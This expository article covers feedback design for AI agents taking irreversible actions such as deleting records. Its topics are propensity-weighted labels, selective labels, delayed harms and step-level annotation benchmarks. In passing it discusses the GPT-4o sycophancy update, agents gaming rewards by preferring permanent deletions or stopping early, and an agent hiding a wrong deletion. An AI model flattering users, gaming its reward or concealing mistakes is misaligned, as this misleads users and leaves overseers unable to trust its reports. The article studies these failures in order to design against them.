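*A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data in which only some of the good examples carry a label and the rest could be good or bad. These methods use the *propensity* e, the chance that a good example receives a label, which can vary with the example. If bad examples never receive praise, then

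chance of praise = e × chance that the action is good.

Suppose the manager praises 10% of good clean-ups, because she notices that searches run faster, but only 1% of good questions. If she praises 8% of all clean-ups and 0.9% of all questions, then 80% of the clean-ups and 90% of the questions were good. A learner that treats silence as disapproval would conclude that clean-ups are almost nine times as likely to be good as questions. To correct this error, the developer must know what share of good actions the manager praises for each kind of action. The developer can estimate these shares by asking her to judge a random sample of the actions she said nothing about.

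### A blocked action has no outcome

*Selective labels* are outcomes that we observe only for actions someone allowed to happen. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) discusses judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail. A defendant can fail to return to court only if the judge releases him, so the records don't show whether detained defendants would have returned. Likewise, a manager who blocks a deletion because she predicts it would do harm never learns whether she was right.

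*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a lender that wanted to automate its loan decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the lender could tell from the repayment record which of them was right, but it had no such record for loans that the officer had refused and the system would have approved.

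Suppose agents request 1,000 deletions, and a manager allows 940 and blocks 60. The company considers replacing her with an automatic gatekeeper and checks what the gatekeeper would have decided on the same requests. It would have allowed 900 of the deletions she allowed, 9 of which did harm, and 50 of those she blocked. Because those 50 never ran, anywhere from none to all of them might have been harmful. The gatekeeper would therefore have allowed between 9 and 59 harmful deletions, or 0.9% to 6.2% of the 950 it let through. A log ten times as long with the same proportions would give the same percentage range.

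A randomised trial can be more precise if people make the final decision in both groups. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that shows why. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 deletion requests to managers who work alone and 1,000 to managers who see an AI system's advice. The first group allows 940 deletions, 12 of them harmful, and the second allows 930, 7 of them harmful. Both groups received about the same number of harmful requests, so the advised managers must have blocked about 5 more of them. They blocked 10 more requests in total, so the other 5 or so were harmless. The company learns this without knowing how many requests were harmful, just as we can learn the difference between two scores from a comparison without learning the zero point.

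The gap in the data can persist as a model retrains on the results of its own decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every model the developer might deploy accepts only one kind of case, and all of the accepted cases turn out the same way, so retraining on them provides no information about the cases the model rejects. An agent that has learned never to delete invoices likewise collects no evidence that some are safe to delete. This is often acceptable for irreversible actions, but the agent's clean record does not prove that its refusals are right.

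Agreement among experts can partly replace the missing outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often can't solve the problem, and proposes adding labels where experts consistently make the same decision. If ten managers independently block the deletion of unpaid invoices, the developer can record the deletion as bad without trying it. But experts can all make the same mistake, so the developer should keep these labels separate from observed outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach to predicting neurological recovery. It uses standard measures for patients whose outcome is certain, and experts' guesses for those whose recovery nobody could observe.

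### Harms that appear after the label

An allowed action has an outcome, but it may come too late to affect the label. Composer's users respond within an hour of an edit. Suppose 1% of deletions eventually do harm, and people discover the harm at a steady rate over the following year. Out of 10,000 deletions, 100 will do harm, but there is only about a 1% chance that anyone discovers a case in the first hour. By the time people have discovered half of the cases, a developer who releases a new version of the agent every five hours could have released almost 900.

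OpenAI had a related problem with a chatbot in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

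Some developers therefore look at what happens to an agent's work later. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, collected 151,837 segments of work by coding agents in real use. A segment could be labeled by whether the project accepted the proposed change it belonged to, or by *code survival*, the share of the segment's lines that remained in the final accepted change. Models trained to predict survival were better at telling good work from bad than those trained to predict acceptance, probably because several segments can contribute to one accepted change. But only 6% of segments had an acceptance label and 4% had a survival label.

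When Wang and colleagues trained models only on benchmark results, the models predicted real outcomes no better than guessing. To make use of the unlabelled segments, the researchers had an AI model mark each one for 24 features, such as misunderstood instructions, risky actions taken without permission, and user requests to undo the work. They then trained a model to predict both these features and the outcomes.

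Labeling a change as good because nobody has undone it is dangerous when the change is irreversible. The label is only informative if people undo work they dislike, and nobody can undo a permanent deletion. An agent rewarded for changes that persist would get full reward for every deletion and less, on average, for archiving, because staff sometimes restore archived records.

A safer method is to record "no harm found after 30 days" instead of "good", and to update the record later. If the developer knows from older cases how quickly harms are discovered, she can estimate how many have not been found yet. In the example, about 8 of the 100 harmful deletions would be known after a month. Multiplying that count by 12 gives roughly the right total, although with so few cases the estimate would typically be off by about a third.

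### Labelling each step

A delayed complaint also has to be traced to the action that caused it. In *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026), Cursor reported that this is becoming harder because a single attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. One alternative is to have people label every step.

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled each of the 8,509 steps in 1,000 tool-use trajectories. A step got +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The 0 label allows an agent to explore without penalty. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also got −1 until the agent corrected the error or moved on to something unrelated.

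Two experts labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. They had seen the official solutions and suggested labels from three AI models, which could have pushed them towards the same answers. Fan and colleagues therefore had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. These labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps, so the suggestions probably didn't determine most of the answers. The rule about later steps may also have raised agreement, because experts who spot the same early mistake will agree on many of the steps after it.

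For irreversible actions, the first error matters most because later steps may not be able to repair it. AI judges are worse at finding this error than at labelling steps in general. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but correctly located the first error, or the absence of one, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The judges that Fan and colleagues examined closely tended to label too many steps correct. Newer models may do better.

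The share of correct steps can also reward giving up. The weakest agent in the study completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often stopped early on hard tasks, leaving less time for mistakes. As with Composer's questions, a measure that does not penalise inaction favours an agent that does little.

Fan and colleagues told their AI judges to consider only the information available at each step, which should reduce hindsight bias. But the rule about later steps needs to change for permanent mistakes. An agent that has deleted the wrong records can admit the mistake but not correct it. A strict annotator might give −1 both to an honest report and to one that hides the deletion, which would leave the agent no reason to be honest. The developer should have the report labelled separately from the action.

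### Choosing a format

A developer can choose the feedback for each kind of action in four steps, starting with whether anyone can undo it.

1. **Reversibility.** If the developer can restore the starting state, she should run the alternatives on copies and have raters compare the results, with "none of these" as an option. If not, raters should compare the plans before the agent acts, with doing nothing on the list, and then label the action it takes.
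2. **Cost of harm.** The developer estimates a, b and the value of asking or waiting, and calculates how sure the agent must be before it acts. If she can't safely collect the hundreds or thousands of labels needed to test a high threshold, the agent should ask a person every time.
3. **Rarity of bad actions.** If nearly every action is acceptable, raters should label single actions and flag severe harm separately. They should also label some planted failures, which show whether they are still paying attention after hundreds of harmless cases. Comparisons are worth their cost mainly between plans that have already passed as acceptable.
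4. **Time to feedback.** If harm appears within minutes, users' reactions can serve as labels. If it takes months, raters should judge the decision on what the agent knew at the time, and the developer should record the outcome separately, with a date. Until then, she should treat silence as missing data.

The answers lead to different feedback for different tasks:

| Task | Can anyone undo it? | Cost of a mistake | Bad actions | Time to feedback | Suitable feedback |
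|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a code edit | Yes, at once | A few seconds | Common | Seconds | Labels from acceptances and rejections |
| Email a customer | Only before sending | A lost customer | Uncommon | Days | Comparison of drafts, including "send nothing", then a label on the sent email |
| Archive old records | Yes, with some work | Hours of staff time | Uncommon | Days | Comparison on copies of the database, then labels on live actions |
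| Delete old records | No | Lost invoices or a lawsuit | Rare | Months | Comparison of plans, a label on the chosen plan, and dated outcome records |

*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses both formats to train a program that supervises coding agents. The program learns from labels whether to allow an action, redirect the agent or pause it until a person supplies information or permission. It then learns from comparisons how to write more useful advice once it has decided to intervene. Before training on comparisons, the researchers freeze the part of the program that makes the decision, so a preference for better-worded advice can't change whether a deletion goes ahead.
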